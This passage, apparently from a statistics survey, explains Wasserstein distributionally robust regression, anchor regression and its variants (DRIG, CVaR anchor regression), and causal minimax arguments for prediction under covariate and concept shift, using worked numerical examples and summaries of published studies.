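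*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to an adversary that reweights K known groups. The algorithm allows a Kullback–Leibler penalty as well as χ². It also works with no penalty, so it can protect against a target made up entirely of the worst group. It needs about d/ε² observations from each group, which matches the best possible rate for convex group DRO up to logarithmic factors. It applies momentum to the K group weights instead of the model's parameters, which saves memory in large models. However, the condition on active inputs must hold in every group and for every possible neuron, whereas the earlier result required it only for the best neuron under Q*.

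## The case for guarding against moved inputs

Wasserstein DRO can guard against inputs absent from the source data, because its adversary moves observations instead of reweighting them. In linear regression, this is equivalent to adding a familiar penalty on large coefficients. However, the usual version moves each input without changing its output, so it is doubtful that the method guards against covariate shift.

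### The cost of moving data

The type-2 Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest average of ‖x′ − x‖² over all ways of moving probability from points x in one distribution to points x′ in the other. In the earlier example with source inputs between 0 and 1 and target inputs between 2 and 3, the smallest average comes from moving every input by 2, so the distance is 2, whereas the χ² and Kullback–Leibler divergences are infinite. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) recommends the Wasserstein distance for such cases. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi likewise argue in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) that a Wasserstein ball gives some robustness to unseen data.

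In regression the adversary moves pairs (x, y), so the cost must also cover changes in the output. The usual choice forbids them:

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x′ − x‖² if y′ = y, and ∞ otherwise.

The Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every distribution that the adversary can reach by moving the sample's observations an average squared distance of at most r². The adversary can therefore move some observations far and leave others in place.

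The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but a duality result reduces the search to a single number γ. As Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, state it, for a loss ℓ,

sup over Q in the ball of E_Q[ℓ] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γr² + (1/n) Σ φ_γ(xᵢ, yᵢ) },

where φ_γ(x, y) = sup over x′ of { ℓ(x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² }.

Here γ sets the size of the penalty for moving an input. For each observation separately, the adversary finds the move that maximizes the loss minus this penalty. Sinha and colleagues train neural networks this way with γ fixed in advance. They draw an observation, move its input to increase the loss minus the penalty, and update the network on the moved input. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the search for the worst move is a concave problem and therefore easy to solve. Training took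 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

### Robust regression as penalised regression

For a linear model, the search has an exact solution. Let eᵢ = yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ be the error on observation i, and let s be the root-mean-square error over the sample. Moving xᵢ a distance t along β, in the direction that makes the error worse, raises its size to |eᵢ| + t‖β‖. The adversary therefore maximises (|eᵢ| + t‖β‖)² − γt². If γ exceeds ‖β‖², the best distance is t = ‖β‖|eᵢ|/(γ − ‖β‖²), which gives

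φ_γ(xᵢ, yᵢ) = γeᵢ²/(γ − ‖β‖²).

For a smaller γ, the adversary gains without limit by moving further. Averaging over the sample leaves γr² + γs²/(γ − ‖β‖²) to minimise. The minimum is at γ = ‖β‖² + s‖β‖/r, and the worst-case squared loss is

(s + r‖β‖)².

With s = 1, ‖β‖ = 2 and r = 0.1, the worst-case squared loss is (1 + 0.2)² = 1.44, compared with an ordinary loss of 1. The multiplier is γ = 24, and the two terms of the dual are 0.24 and 1.2. In the worst case, each observation moves a distance r|eᵢ|/s, so those with the largest errors move furthest, even if the errors are only noise.

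Squaring does not change which β is best, so the robust fit minimises s + r‖β‖, the root-mean-square error plus a penalty. The penalty depends on the distance used in the cost. If that distance is the largest change in any single input, the penalty is r times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Blanchet and colleagues point out that the resulting method is the square-root lasso, an established method that sets many coefficients to zero.

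*Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) derives similar penalties for type-1 balls, which limit the average distance the data moves. When only the inputs can move, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus a multiple of r‖β‖. The result covers losses that grow at most linearly with the error, such as the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones. Squared loss would make the worst case infinite, because moving a fraction r/D of the data by a distance D moves the data by only r on average but adds about rD‖β‖² to the loss, and D has no upper limit.

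Ridge regression, which penalises ‖β‖² instead of ‖β‖, corresponds to a weaker adversary. In *Tikhonov Regularization is Optimal Transport Robust under Martingale Constraints*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) require each observation's moves to average zero, so the adversary can scatter an input around its original position but cannot shift it to one side. The cross term in the square then vanishes, and the worst case is s² + r²‖β‖², which is 1.04 instead of 1.44 in the same example. They also let each average move differ from zero by a small amount, which produces a range of penalties between the two.

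### Outputs left behind

An adversary that moves inputs while keeping outputs fixed can break the relation between them. Suppose the true relation is y = 2x without noise, and the adversary moves the observation (1, 2) to (1.1, 2). Under a covariate shift, an input of 1.1 would come with an output of 2.2, so the true relation could never produce the new pair, and the correct line now has an error of 0.2. Blanchet and colleagues nonetheless describe the ball with fixed outputs as allowing ambiguity only in the inputs, and Duchi and colleagues count it among the methods that consider shifts in the distribution of X.

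For a linear truth β* with constant noise variance σ², we can compute what the worst case would be if outputs followed the truth. Over all input distributions within r of the source, it is

σ² + (√E_P[((β − β*)ᵀX)²] + r‖β − β*‖)².

This is lowest at β = β* for every radius. The appropriate penalty would therefore pull the coefficients towards the unknown β*, rather than towards zero as the usual penalty does.

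The damage is easy to calculate for one input with E_P[X²] = 1, a true slope of 2 and noise variance 1. With unlimited data, ERM recovers the slope exactly. The robust fit uses the slope b that minimises √(1 + (2 − b)²) + r|b|. The last column of the table gives its excess error on a target where every input is multiplied by 1 + r, which puts the target inputs at distance r from the source.

| Radius r | Slope b | Excess error on source | Excess error on target |
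|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4.00 | 14.44 |

ERM has no excess error in any of these cases. The penalty adds the most error when the inputs spread out, because the error from a slope that is too small grows with the size of the input.

These targets are not in the ball, because stretching the inputs also spreads out the outputs, and every distribution in the ball has the same outputs as the training sample. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues emphasise this restriction, call the resulting model of the data "counterintuitive", and prefer to let outputs move at a finite transport cost. The ball can then include true input shifts, along with many other distributions. If a unit change in y has the same transport cost as a unit change in x, a radius of 1.12 is enough to include the target with inputs 1.5 times as large. At that radius,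 the robust slope is about 0.89 and its excess error on that target is 2.8, compared with 0.75 when outputs cannot move.

This shrinkage depends partly on noise. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 2 and noiseless outputs 2 and 4, the fit stays at the true slope of 2 for any radius below 1.14, because a small change in slope raises the root-mean-square error faster than it lowers the penalty. Ridge regression shrinks the slope even on these noiseless data.

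In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) raise the same objection in classification. The standard robust error compares the prediction at a moved input with the label probabilities at the original input, and they show that the true label probabilities do not minimise it. In a test with one input and 60,000 observations, a small network trained on this error did not converge to the true probabilities. Their alternative compares the prediction at the moved input with the true probabilities at that same input, so the true probabilities do minimise it.

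Calculating the corrected error requires the true probabilities, which are unknown. But Pang and colleagues prove that if a distance measures the error, the corrected and standard errors differ by at most a constant C. C is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities that the adversary can cause by moving the input. Minimising the standard error therefore reduces the corrected error at first. In a second simulation, C was about 0.12, and the corrected error began to rise once the standard error fell below that level.

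Another way to avoid the problem is not to perturb the inputs. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) considers decisions at a new input where training data are scarce. It assumes a pure covariate shift and restricts the adversary to distributions of Y given X that are close, in Wasserstein distance, to both of two separate estimates. Like robust bias-aware regression, this method treats the relation between X and Y as fixed but uncertain.

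### When the output should stay still

Holding the outputs fixed is appropriate if the inputs contain measurement error. Suppose a clinic replaces an accurate blood-pressure monitor with a less accurate one. This changes the recorded pressure but not the patient's risk. In the example with a true slope of 2, let the new monitor's errors have mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The average squared error from the slope and the faulty readings is then (2 − b)² + 0.25b², which is 1.00 at b = 2 and 0.80 at b = 1.6. The worst case of Li and colleagues with r = 0.5 has exactly this form, so ridge regression finds the best slope.

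This defence is unnecessary if the training inputs already contain the same errors, because ERM then learns the right slope for them without a penalty. It is also too conservative with many inputs, because the adversary can concentrate all the error in the direction of β. If ten inputs have independent errors of equal size, a ball large enough to contain them makes the penalty ten times too strong. The shift is a concept shift, since the relation between the recorded input and the output has changed.

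*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017) considers a related case in images, where "style" features can change while the label stays the same. For example, photographing the same object in different light should not change its label. The paper uses a Wasserstein distance to measure shifts in the distribution of style features given the label. The method has to treat these features separately from those that determine what the object is.

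Sinha and colleagues defend the method for small perturbations, such as changes to an image that a person would not notice. These hardly change the true output, so keeping the output fixed when the input moves does little harm. In the table above, a radius of 0.1 leads to only 0.01 of excess error. But a small radius offers little protection against a large shift, and it limits only the average distance the data moves. In a type-1 ball of radius 0.1, for example, the adversary can move 1% of the data by 10 units.

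The remaining defence is that the penalty prevents overfitting. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues choose a ball large enough to contain, with high confidence, the distribution that produced the sample, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the expected loss for new data from the same source. In general the radius must be of order n^(−1/(d+1)) for d inputs, but they show that order 1/√n is enough for linear models with bounded coefficients. With ten inputs and 1,000 observations, these radii are 0.53 and 0.03, leaving out constants. Blanchet and colleagues also arrive at order 1/√n, but they require only that the ball contain some distribution whose best fit has the true coefficients.

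This is a good argument for the penalty, but it concerns sampling error, which, unlike a shift, disappears as data accumulate. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most guarantees for DRO require the radius to shrink to zero and so support DRO as a remedy for overfitting, though their own bounds on the target risk allow a fixed radius.

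### Neural networks

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, extend the theory from linear models to neural networks. They assume that f* is smooth but has no fixed formula. Their adversary can move outputs as well as inputs, so the ball also includes concept shifts. For a small radius, they show that the worst-case risk is close to the ordinary risk plus r times the typical size of the loss's gradient. If outputs stay still and the loss is squared, the added term is

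2r √E_P[(f(X) − Y)² ‖∇f(X)‖²].

This penalises functions that are steep where their errors are large. For a linear function, the penalty reduces to 2rs‖β‖, the middle term in the expansion of (s + r‖β‖)².

Liu and colleagues limit the steepness of the network by a constant K, which makes the class misspecified because f* may be steeper than the network can be. Let W be the network's width, L its depth and a the smoothness of f*. For squared loss and a type-2 ball, the excess worst-case risk is, up to logarithms, at most of order

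W√L/√n + K^(−2a/(d+1)) + rK + r².

The first term is sampling error and the second is misspecification error. A larger K reduces misspecification but requires a wider network and lets the adversary do more damage. Unlike the straight line fitted to a curve, this class can get arbitrarily close to f* if K grows with the sample size.

With the best choice of K and a radius that shrinks fast enough, the bound is of order n^(−2a/(2d+5a)). For ten inputs and a = 2, this is n^(−2/15), and the radius has to shrink like 1/√n. Halving the bound then takes about 180 times as much data, compared with 11 times at the best rate for ordinary regression. Liu and colleagues have no matching lower bound, so the true rate may be faster. The same bound applies to the squared distance between the fit and f*, but if the radius stays fixed, the bound does not guarantee that the network converges to f*.

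They also compared the method with ERM on simulated data with ten inputs and 1,000 training observations. They replaced up to a quarter of the training data with observations from a shifted distribution, and built a perturbed test set with twice that share of shifted observations. They chose the radius by cross-validation. The table shows the average errors with squared loss over 20 repetitions.

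| Share of training data replaced | Standard test: ERM | Standard test: Wasserstein DRO | Perturbed test: ERM | Perturbed test: Wasserstein DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.088 | 0.973 | 1.099 | 0.982 |
| 10% | 1.149 | 1.068 | 1.446 | 1.284 |
| 25% | 1.290 | 1.217 | 1.555 | 1.377 |

DRO had lower errors throughout, and results with two other losses were similar. But its error was already about 11% lower with no shift, and its advantage on the perturbed test set stayed at about 11% as the shift grew. This suggests that most of the gain came from less overfitting. Comparing DRO with a network trained under an ordinary, well-tuned penalty would help test this explanation, but Liu and colleagues compared it only with ERM. Their shift changed the true function as well as the inputs, halving one coefficient and removing another term, so the experiment does not test covariate shift on its own.

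A classification version of the simulation supports the same conclusion. DRO raised accuracy on the standard test set from 77.2% to 86.8% when there was no shift, but only from 81.3% to 83.0% when a quarter of the training data had reversed labels. ERM, the baseline, did better with the corrupted labels than without them, which suggests it was poorly tuned. On images of handwritten digits with several kinds of distortion, most of DRO's gains were between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points, and ERM was slightly more accurate in one of the 18 comparisons.

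## The case for learning from several environments

When the training data come from several environments, a learner can guard against larger shifts of the same kind as those seen between the environments, without choosing a ball of distributions in advance. The methods in this section assume that the causal mechanism producing Y is fixed but allow hidden variables to affect both X and Y, so a shift in the inputs can change the observed relation between X and Y.

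### A hidden common cause

Suppose that doctors give larger doses of a drug to sicker patients, and that both the drug and the illness cause fatigue. Let X be the dose, Y the patient's fatigue and H the severity of the illness, which nobody records. A small model from Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, fits this story:

X = A + H + ε_X and Y = X + 2H + ε_Y.

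All quantities are deviations from their averages, and H, ε_X and ε_Y are independent, each with variance 1. Some hospitals prescribe more than others, so A is 1 in half of them and −1 in the other half.

One more unit of the drug always adds one unit of fatigue, but a high dose is also a sign of severe illness. In a hospital whose average dose is t, a patient on dose x has an expected severity of (x − t)/2. The average fatigue at that dose is therefore x + (x − t), or 2x − t. If the hospital raises every dose by one unit, this line drops by one unit because each dose now goes to less severely ill patients, so a change in the inputs alone produces a concept shift.

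The predictor bx has a risk in this hospital of

(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

Least squares on the pooled data gives b = 5/3, and its risk grows without limit as t moves away from zero. The causal function is linear and belongs to the model class, but ERM does not find it even with unlimited data. The earlier argument that all methods agree on f* when the model class contains it requires the noise to average zero at every input. That condition fails here because the noise, 2H + ε_Y, tends to be high when the dose is high.

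### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues use a linear structural model, in which each variable is a linear function of the others plus noise:

(X, Y, H) = B·(X, Y, H) + ε + MA.

The fixed matrix B holds the causal effects among the variables. The anchor A is an outside variable, such as a hospital label, that shifts X, Y and H through the fixed matrix M. The learner knows neither matrix. The target follows the same equations, except that a new shift v replaces MA.

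For labelled environments, let μ_e(b) be the mean of the residuals Y − bᵀX in environment e, σ_e²(b) their variance, and w_e the environment's share of the data. Anchor regression minimises

Σ w_e σ_e²(b) + γ Σ w_e μ_e(b)².

The first term is the residual variance within environments. The second penalises a predictor that is too high on average in some environments and too low in others.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst-case risk over all shifts v for which vvᵀ ⪯ γS, where S = M E[AAᵀ]Mᵀ is the second moment of the training shifts. The condition means that (uᵀv)² is at most γuᵀSu for every vector u. These shifts form an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions where the training environments differ most. Its width in every direction is proportional to √γ.

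The proof uses the linearity of the model, which makes the residual under a shift v equal to uᵀ(ε + v) for some vector u that depends on b. Its mean square is the variance of uᵀε plus (uᵀv)². The first term of the objective is this variance, and the second is γuᵀSu, the largest value of (uᵀv)² over shifts v in the ellipsoid.

In the drug example the ellipsoid is the interval from −√γ to √γ, and the best slope is b = 1 + 2/(2 + γ). Three values of γ give familiar methods:

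- With γ = 0, the fit ignores differences between hospitals and returns the slope within each one, b = 2.
- With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared residual, so the fit is least squares on the pooled data. Ordinary regression thus already guards against shifts of the typical size seen in training.
- As γ goes to infinity, b approaches 1, the causal coefficient. This limit is instrumental variables regression, a standard method in econometrics for estimating causal effects.

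The table shows the risk when a new hospital's average dose differs from the training average by t.

| Fit | b | t = 0 | t = 1.8 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within hospitals (γ = 0) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient (γ = ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same risk at every shift, but least squares has lower risk for shifts below 2. Anchor regression with γ = 5 is minimax for shifts up to √5, about 2.24, and has lower risk than the causal coefficient for shifts up to 3.46.

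Instrumental variables regression recovers the causal coefficient only if the environments affect Y through X alone and have no effect on H. Anchor regression does not require this, and its fit may then move away from the causal coefficient. Suppose the hospitals prescribe alike but differ in how ill their patients are, so that A shifts H instead of X. Anchor regression with γ = 5 then gives b = 2.71. At a hospital whose patients are 2 units sicker than average, its risk is 4.35, while the risk of the causal coefficient is 21. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show a case of this kind in which the causal coefficient does worse than least squares at every size of shift.

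The fit is easy to compute. The learner multiplies each environment's average X and Y by √γ, leaves the deviations unchanged, and runs ordinary least squares. The result matches the K-class estimators that econometricians have used since the 1950s. In *Causality and Generalizability*, Jakobsen (2021) shows that K-class estimators in general minimise worst-case risk over bounded interventions on outside variables. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) extends the method to gradient-boosted trees, which are non-linear.

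The objective can also be interpreted without a causal model. If X, Y and A are jointly normal and A is a single continuous variable, the objective equals a quantile of the risk across values of A, and γ = 2.7 gives the 90th percentile. In an early test, Rothenhäusler and colleagues predicted 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington from the weather, with the day as the anchor. A γ of about 2 lowered the 90th percentile of the daily error by 10% compared with least squares. They chose γ on the same held-out data they used to measure this gain, which somewhat overstates it.

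### Shifts in variance and weak signals

Anchor regression uses only differences in averages. Suppose that half the hospitals prescribe more erratically, adding to each dose a random amount with mean zero and variance 2. The mean residual is then zero in every hospital for every b, so anchor regression returns the least-squares slope of 5/3 for any γ.

Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a method, DRIG, that can use this information. It minimises the loss in the environment where the loss is smallest, plus γ times the average amount by which the losses in the other environments exceed it. With γ = 5, it gives b = 1.29 for the erratic hospitals, the same slope that anchor regression gives when the average doses differ. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG protects against shifts in more directions than anchor regression whenever the training shifts also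 change the variances. When only the means change, the two methods are identical. DRIG's basic guarantee requires a reference environment in which the shifts are smallest.

Both methods perform poorly when the environments hardly differ. In a simulation in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, the outcome Y depends only on an input X₁. A second input, X₂ = Y/2 + noise + 0.3A, is an effect of Y, so its correct coefficient is zero. The anchor A is −1, 0 or 1 and adds a variance of only 0.06 to X₂, so the data contain little sign that the relation between X₂ and Y is unstable. Anchor regression and DRIG were both much further from the correct coefficients than the paper's own estimators, including one that did not use the anchor.

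### Large shifts that are rare

An average over environments can also hide a few extreme ones. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example with two inputs and a two-part hidden variable H:

X = δ + H + ε_X and Y = H₁ + H₂ + ε_Y.

The inputs have no causal effect on Y here, but they help to predict it because they carry information about H. In 90% of the data the shift δ is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and in the other 10% it is (0, 3) or (0, −3). The average squared shift is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 along the first input and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 along the second. The ellipsoid is therefore a circle with radius √(0.9γ), and it reaches the rare shifts only if γ is at least 10. It then also covers shifts of size 3 along the first input, although no shift along that input was larger than 1 in training.

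Londschien replaces the average in the penalty with CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of the environments:

Σ w_e σ_e²(b) + γ CVaR_α(μ_e(b)²).

Setting α = 1 recovers ordinary anchor regression. For smaller α, this objective equals the worst-case risk over a union of ellipsoids, one for each way of reweighting the training environments with density ratios of at most 1/α. If α is no larger than the smallest environment's share, the union is the smallest convex set that contains the training shifts and their mirror images, scaled by √γ. In the example, α = 0.1 and γ = 1 already give a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±3), which contains every training shift and little else.

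The population risks follow from the model, in which the noise in Y has variance 2 in the common environments and 1 in the rare ones.

| Fit | Coefficients | Risk in common environments | Risk in rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.34, 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Group DRO | 0.34, 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09, 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 0.41, 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
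| Causal coefficients | 0, 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Ordinary anchor regression has to shrink both coefficients equally. The CVaR version mainly shrinks the second, which the rare shifts make unreliable, and has lower risk in both kinds of environment. No choice of γ brings the ordinary method's risk in the rare environments below 2.69. Group DRO stays close to least squares because the extra noise in the common environments raises their total risk. CVaR anchor regression avoids this by applying the worst case only to the mean residuals. Minimax regret also cancels noise that does not depend on the predictor, but Londschien points out that it leaves a distortion when the noise in the inputs differs between environments.

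Using the tail average increases the variance of the estimates. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, or any other with elliptical contours, the CVaR version fits the same coefficients as ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ. For normal shifts and α = 0.1, that γ is about 4.4 times as large. The ordinary method is then the better choice because its estimates have less variance. In simulations of three models with non-elliptical shifts or a misspecified class, smaller values of α lowered the risk once there were about 1,000 observations.

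When environment e has n_e observations, its squared average residual overestimates μ_e² by σ_e²/n_e on average, so a small or noisy environment can look shifted when it is not. If all environments have the same size, this bias also prevents the effective penalty from exceeding n_e, however large γ is. Subtracting an estimate of the bias corrects the overestimate but makes the objective non-convex.

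Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares. The models predicted the logarithm of the total amount paid from the distance, duration, time of day and similar inputs, with the 261 pickup zones as environments. Londschien trained them on about 6 million trips from July 2019 and tested them on 202,790 trips from April 2020, when the pandemic had changed travel in the city. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while leaving the overall error about the same. This held for a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network, although the theorem covers only the linear model. The test shows that better settings exist, but not how to find them in advance, because Londschien matched the settings by their overall error on the April 2020 data, which would not have been available in July 2019.

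### When the causal function is minimax

The causal coefficient was too cautious for moderate changes in dose, and a poor choice when the patients' severity changed. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out when the causal function is the right answer, including in non-linear models. They write Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ contains the effects of H and the remaining noise. They consider interventions that change X, directly or through an anchor, and leave ξ alone. The risk of any predictor g is then

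E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

The causal function has a risk of E[ξ²] under every such intervention. Other predictors can do better only through the last term, which comes from the dependence between X and H. If an intervention removes this dependence, as a trial does when it assigns doses at random, the last term vanishes and every other predictor has a risk of at least E[ξ²]. The causal function is therefore minimax whenever the set of possible shifts includes at least one such intervention. Christiansen and colleagues prove that it is the unique minimax solution for linear models if the shifts can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

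When interventions only add a bounded amount to X, they preserve its link with H, and the causal function is generally not minimax. In the drug example with shifts of at most √5, the causal coefficient has a worst-case risk of 5.00, compared with 4.43 for anchor regression. Christiansen and colleagues show that the worst-case mean squared distance between the causal function and a better predictor is at most 4 Var(ξ). The bound is loose in this example, where it equals 20 and the actual distance is 0.57.

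A predictor that improves on the causal function relies on the chosen set of shifts to do so. It still does at least as well as the causal function in the worst case if the true set is smaller, but it can do worse if the true set extends beyond the chosen one, as anchor regression with γ = 5 does for shifts beyond 3.46. The risk is greatest when an intervention can change how strongly H affects X. Christiansen and colleagues construct models that produce identical training data but respond differently to such interventions. In that case, every linear predictor except the causal one can perform arbitrarily badly.

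Knowing all the causal relations does not automatically determine which predictor to use either. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes a case in which a published rule compares two predictors by their source risk and selects the one with the higher worst-case risk.

The predictors so far apply a single rule in every environment, but a learner who can see the target inputs can adapt the rule to each environment. In the original drug example, the average fatigue at dose x is 2x − t, where t is the hospital's average dose. A regression on both the patient's dose and the hospital's average dose can learn this rule from the training hospitals. Its risk is 3 at every t. Every single slope in the table has a higher risk, except the within-hospital slope at t = 0, where the two risks are equal.

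Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue for using relations of this kind, which change with the environment. In their simulation, the distribution of the hidden variable differed between environments, and a regression on X alone learned a downward slope although Y rose with X within every environment. Several methods designed for multiple environments, including group DRO, produced a similar error. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs recovered the upward slope, and adding an observed proxy for the hidden variable improved predictions further. This approach still assumes that the target differs from the training environments for the same reason they differ from one another. If the new hospital's average dose is high because its patients are sicker, the correct line is 2x + t, and the learned rule adjusts predictions in the wrong direction.

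### Directions that never shifted in training

Anchor regression's guarantee covers larger shifts in the directions seen in training, but not shifts in other directions. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how well any method can do when the target environment also shifts in new directions. Their model is X = A_e + η and Y = β*ᵀX + ξ, where the shift A_e changes between environments, and the noise terms η and ξ may be correlated.

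The training data determine β* only along directions in which A_e varied. With data from a single hospital, for example, the learner can see that fatigue rises by 2 for each unit of dose, but not how much of that rise the drug causes. A strong drug effect with little confounding produces the same data as a weak effect with a lot of confounding. This ambiguity does not matter if the target shifts only in directions already seen, because every explanation that fits the data then implies the same worst-case risk. If the target shifts in a new direction, different explanations imply different worst-case risks, and the learner cannot tell from the data which is right. Kostin and colleagues call the robust risk partially identified in this case.

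They propose minimising the largest of the possible robust risks, assuming that β* has length at most C. Let β_S be the part of β* that the training shifts reveal, and let K = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²) be the greatest possible length of the rest. The largest robust risk of a coefficient vector b is

γ′(K + ‖b_new‖)² + γ(β_S − b)ᵀM_S(β_S − b) + the risk without any shift.

Here M_S describes the shifts in directions already seen, b_new is the part of b in the new directions, and γ′ bounds the squared size of the new shifts. The first term assumes that the unknown part of β* is as large as possible and points opposite to b_new, so it penalises any reliance on the new directions. If γ′ is large enough, the best predictor sets b_new to zero, which Kostin and colleagues describe as abstaining from prediction in those directions.

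With a single hospital and C = 3, the expression becomes γ′(3 + |b|)² + 2(b − 2)² + 3. The best slope falls from 2 when γ′ = 0 to 1 when γ′ = 0.5, and reaches zero when γ′ = 4/3. For γ′ = 2, the largest robust risk is 29 for the predictor that abstains and 53 for least squares. These figures assume the least favourable effect, in which the drug reduces fatigue by 3 units per dose. If the drug instead increases fatigue by 1 unit per dose, as in the original example, a shift of √2 gives a risk of 13 for abstaining and 5 for least squares. The method therefore helps only if such unfavourable effects are a real possibility, and a learner who can rule them out should use a tighter bound on β*.

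Anchor regression comes close to the best achievable risk when the new shifts are very small. Kostin and colleagues show that when the shifts are large, its worst-case risk generally grows faster than the best achievable risk, and it may do no better than least squares. They then compared the methods on single-cell measurements of gene activity. In 28 prediction problems, the models predicted one gene's activity from the activity of the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one of those three genes had been knocked out.

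Anchor regression and DRIG did best when the test cells had the same gene knocked out. Once the test data included knockouts of the other input genes, both did worse than least squares. Kostin and colleagues' predictor did better than all of them, and its lead over anchor regression and DRIG grew with the share of new knockouts. Its error changed fairly little as the shifts became stronger.

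## Is the assumed structure right, and does it hold beyond the training inputs?

Whether to correct for a shift depends largely on whether the model class contains the true function, which we can partly check with the source data. But a model may fit every input in the source and still fail on inputs that occur only in the target.

### Testing whether a correction could help

Wen and colleagues turn their game between learner and adversary into a test of the model class. The adversary builds its weights from fixed, non-negative functions of the input,

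w(x) = Σ αⱼ kⱼ(x),

and chooses each coefficient αⱼ between zero and a cap, so that the weights average one over the sample. Each kⱼ might be a smooth bump centred on one training input, or an indicator for a group such as women over 60. A user who expects only the mix of ages to change can limit the adversary to that.

A dominant strategy for the learner is a function in the class whose weighted loss is no higher than any other member's, whichever of the available weights the adversary picks. A class that contains f* always has one, and a class that does not contain f* may have one too if the adversary's options are limited enough, because a dominant strategy does not have to be best at every input.

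Wen and colleagues prove that if a dominant strategy exists, the unweighted fit is also one, provided that equal weights lie in the interior of the adversary's options. The weighted loss of the unweighted fit minus that of the dominant strategy is never negative, and it is zero at equal weights, where the unweighted fit has the lowest loss. This difference is also linear in the adversary's coefficients. If it were positive for some reweighting, a small step from equal weights in the opposite direction would make it negative, which is impossible. The difference is therefore zero for every reweighting.

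The theorem leads to a simple test, in which the learner compares the worst-case losses of the unweighted and robust fits. If the unweighted fit has a higher worst-case loss, it is not a dominant strategy, so none exists. Another member of the class then does better than the unweighted fit for at least one shift in the set, and accurate weights could help to find it.

Finding no gap is weaker evidence that the assumed structure is right. In the earlier example with inputs 1 and 2 and outputs 1 and 4, suppose the source puts weight one third on input 2. ERM then gives b = 5/3, which is also the minimax fit, so there is no gap even though no line through the origin is right. Wen and colleagues consider such coincidences contrived and never met one in their experiments. Noise is a more likely problem. In the earlier version of this example with noise of variance 3 at input 1, ERM's worst-case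 risk was almost as low as the robust fit's, although its line was far off at input 2. Comparing worst-case regrets would have revealed the error.

Wen and colleagues tried the test on linear models in 2014, using a t-test over ten cross-validation folds to allow for sampling error. On simulated data from a straight line, the two losses were close for every adversary. On data from a cubic curve, even an adversary of moderate strength produced a clear gap. They then applied the test to eight public classification datasets, fuel-consumption data for cars from three places, and survival times for 1,523 cancer patients. The gap was significant for the car data and one classification dataset, on liver disorders, but not for the cancer data.

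These results matched the effects of reweighting fairly well. Reweighting lowered the error on shifted test sets for the liver and car data, but on the other datasets it made no significant improvement and sometimes raised the error. Part of this agreement comes from the experiment's design, because Wen and colleagues used the adversary's weights to create the shifted test sets for classification. The car data are better evidence, since the shift between places was natural.

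The result also depends on the adversary's strength. Wen and colleagues chose a medium strength because a weak adversary reveals no gap in any dataset and a strong one reveals a gap in all of them. When they replaced the linear model with a more flexible kernel model, the significant gaps disappeared, so they suggest changing the model as an alternative to correcting for the shift. This evidence covers only reweightings of inputs already in the source data.

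### Why extrapolation needs an assumption

Let f be a function that fits the source perfectly, and let h be any function that is zero at every input the source can produce. Then f + h fits the source equally well, whatever values h takes elsewhere. More source data cannot help us choose between f and f + h, so predicting at inputs the source cannot produce requires assumptions that rule out most choices of h.

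Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, extend this to functions that agree only approximately. Suppose two candidates differ by a root-mean-square distance of at most ε over the source inputs, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. For any procedure that chooses between them from n observations, the chance of a correct choice is at most

Φ(√n · ε / (2σ))

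for at least one of the two, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If ε is 0.01σ, this limit is 56% with 1,000 observations and 94% with 100,000. If the candidates are identical on the source, it stays at 50% forever.

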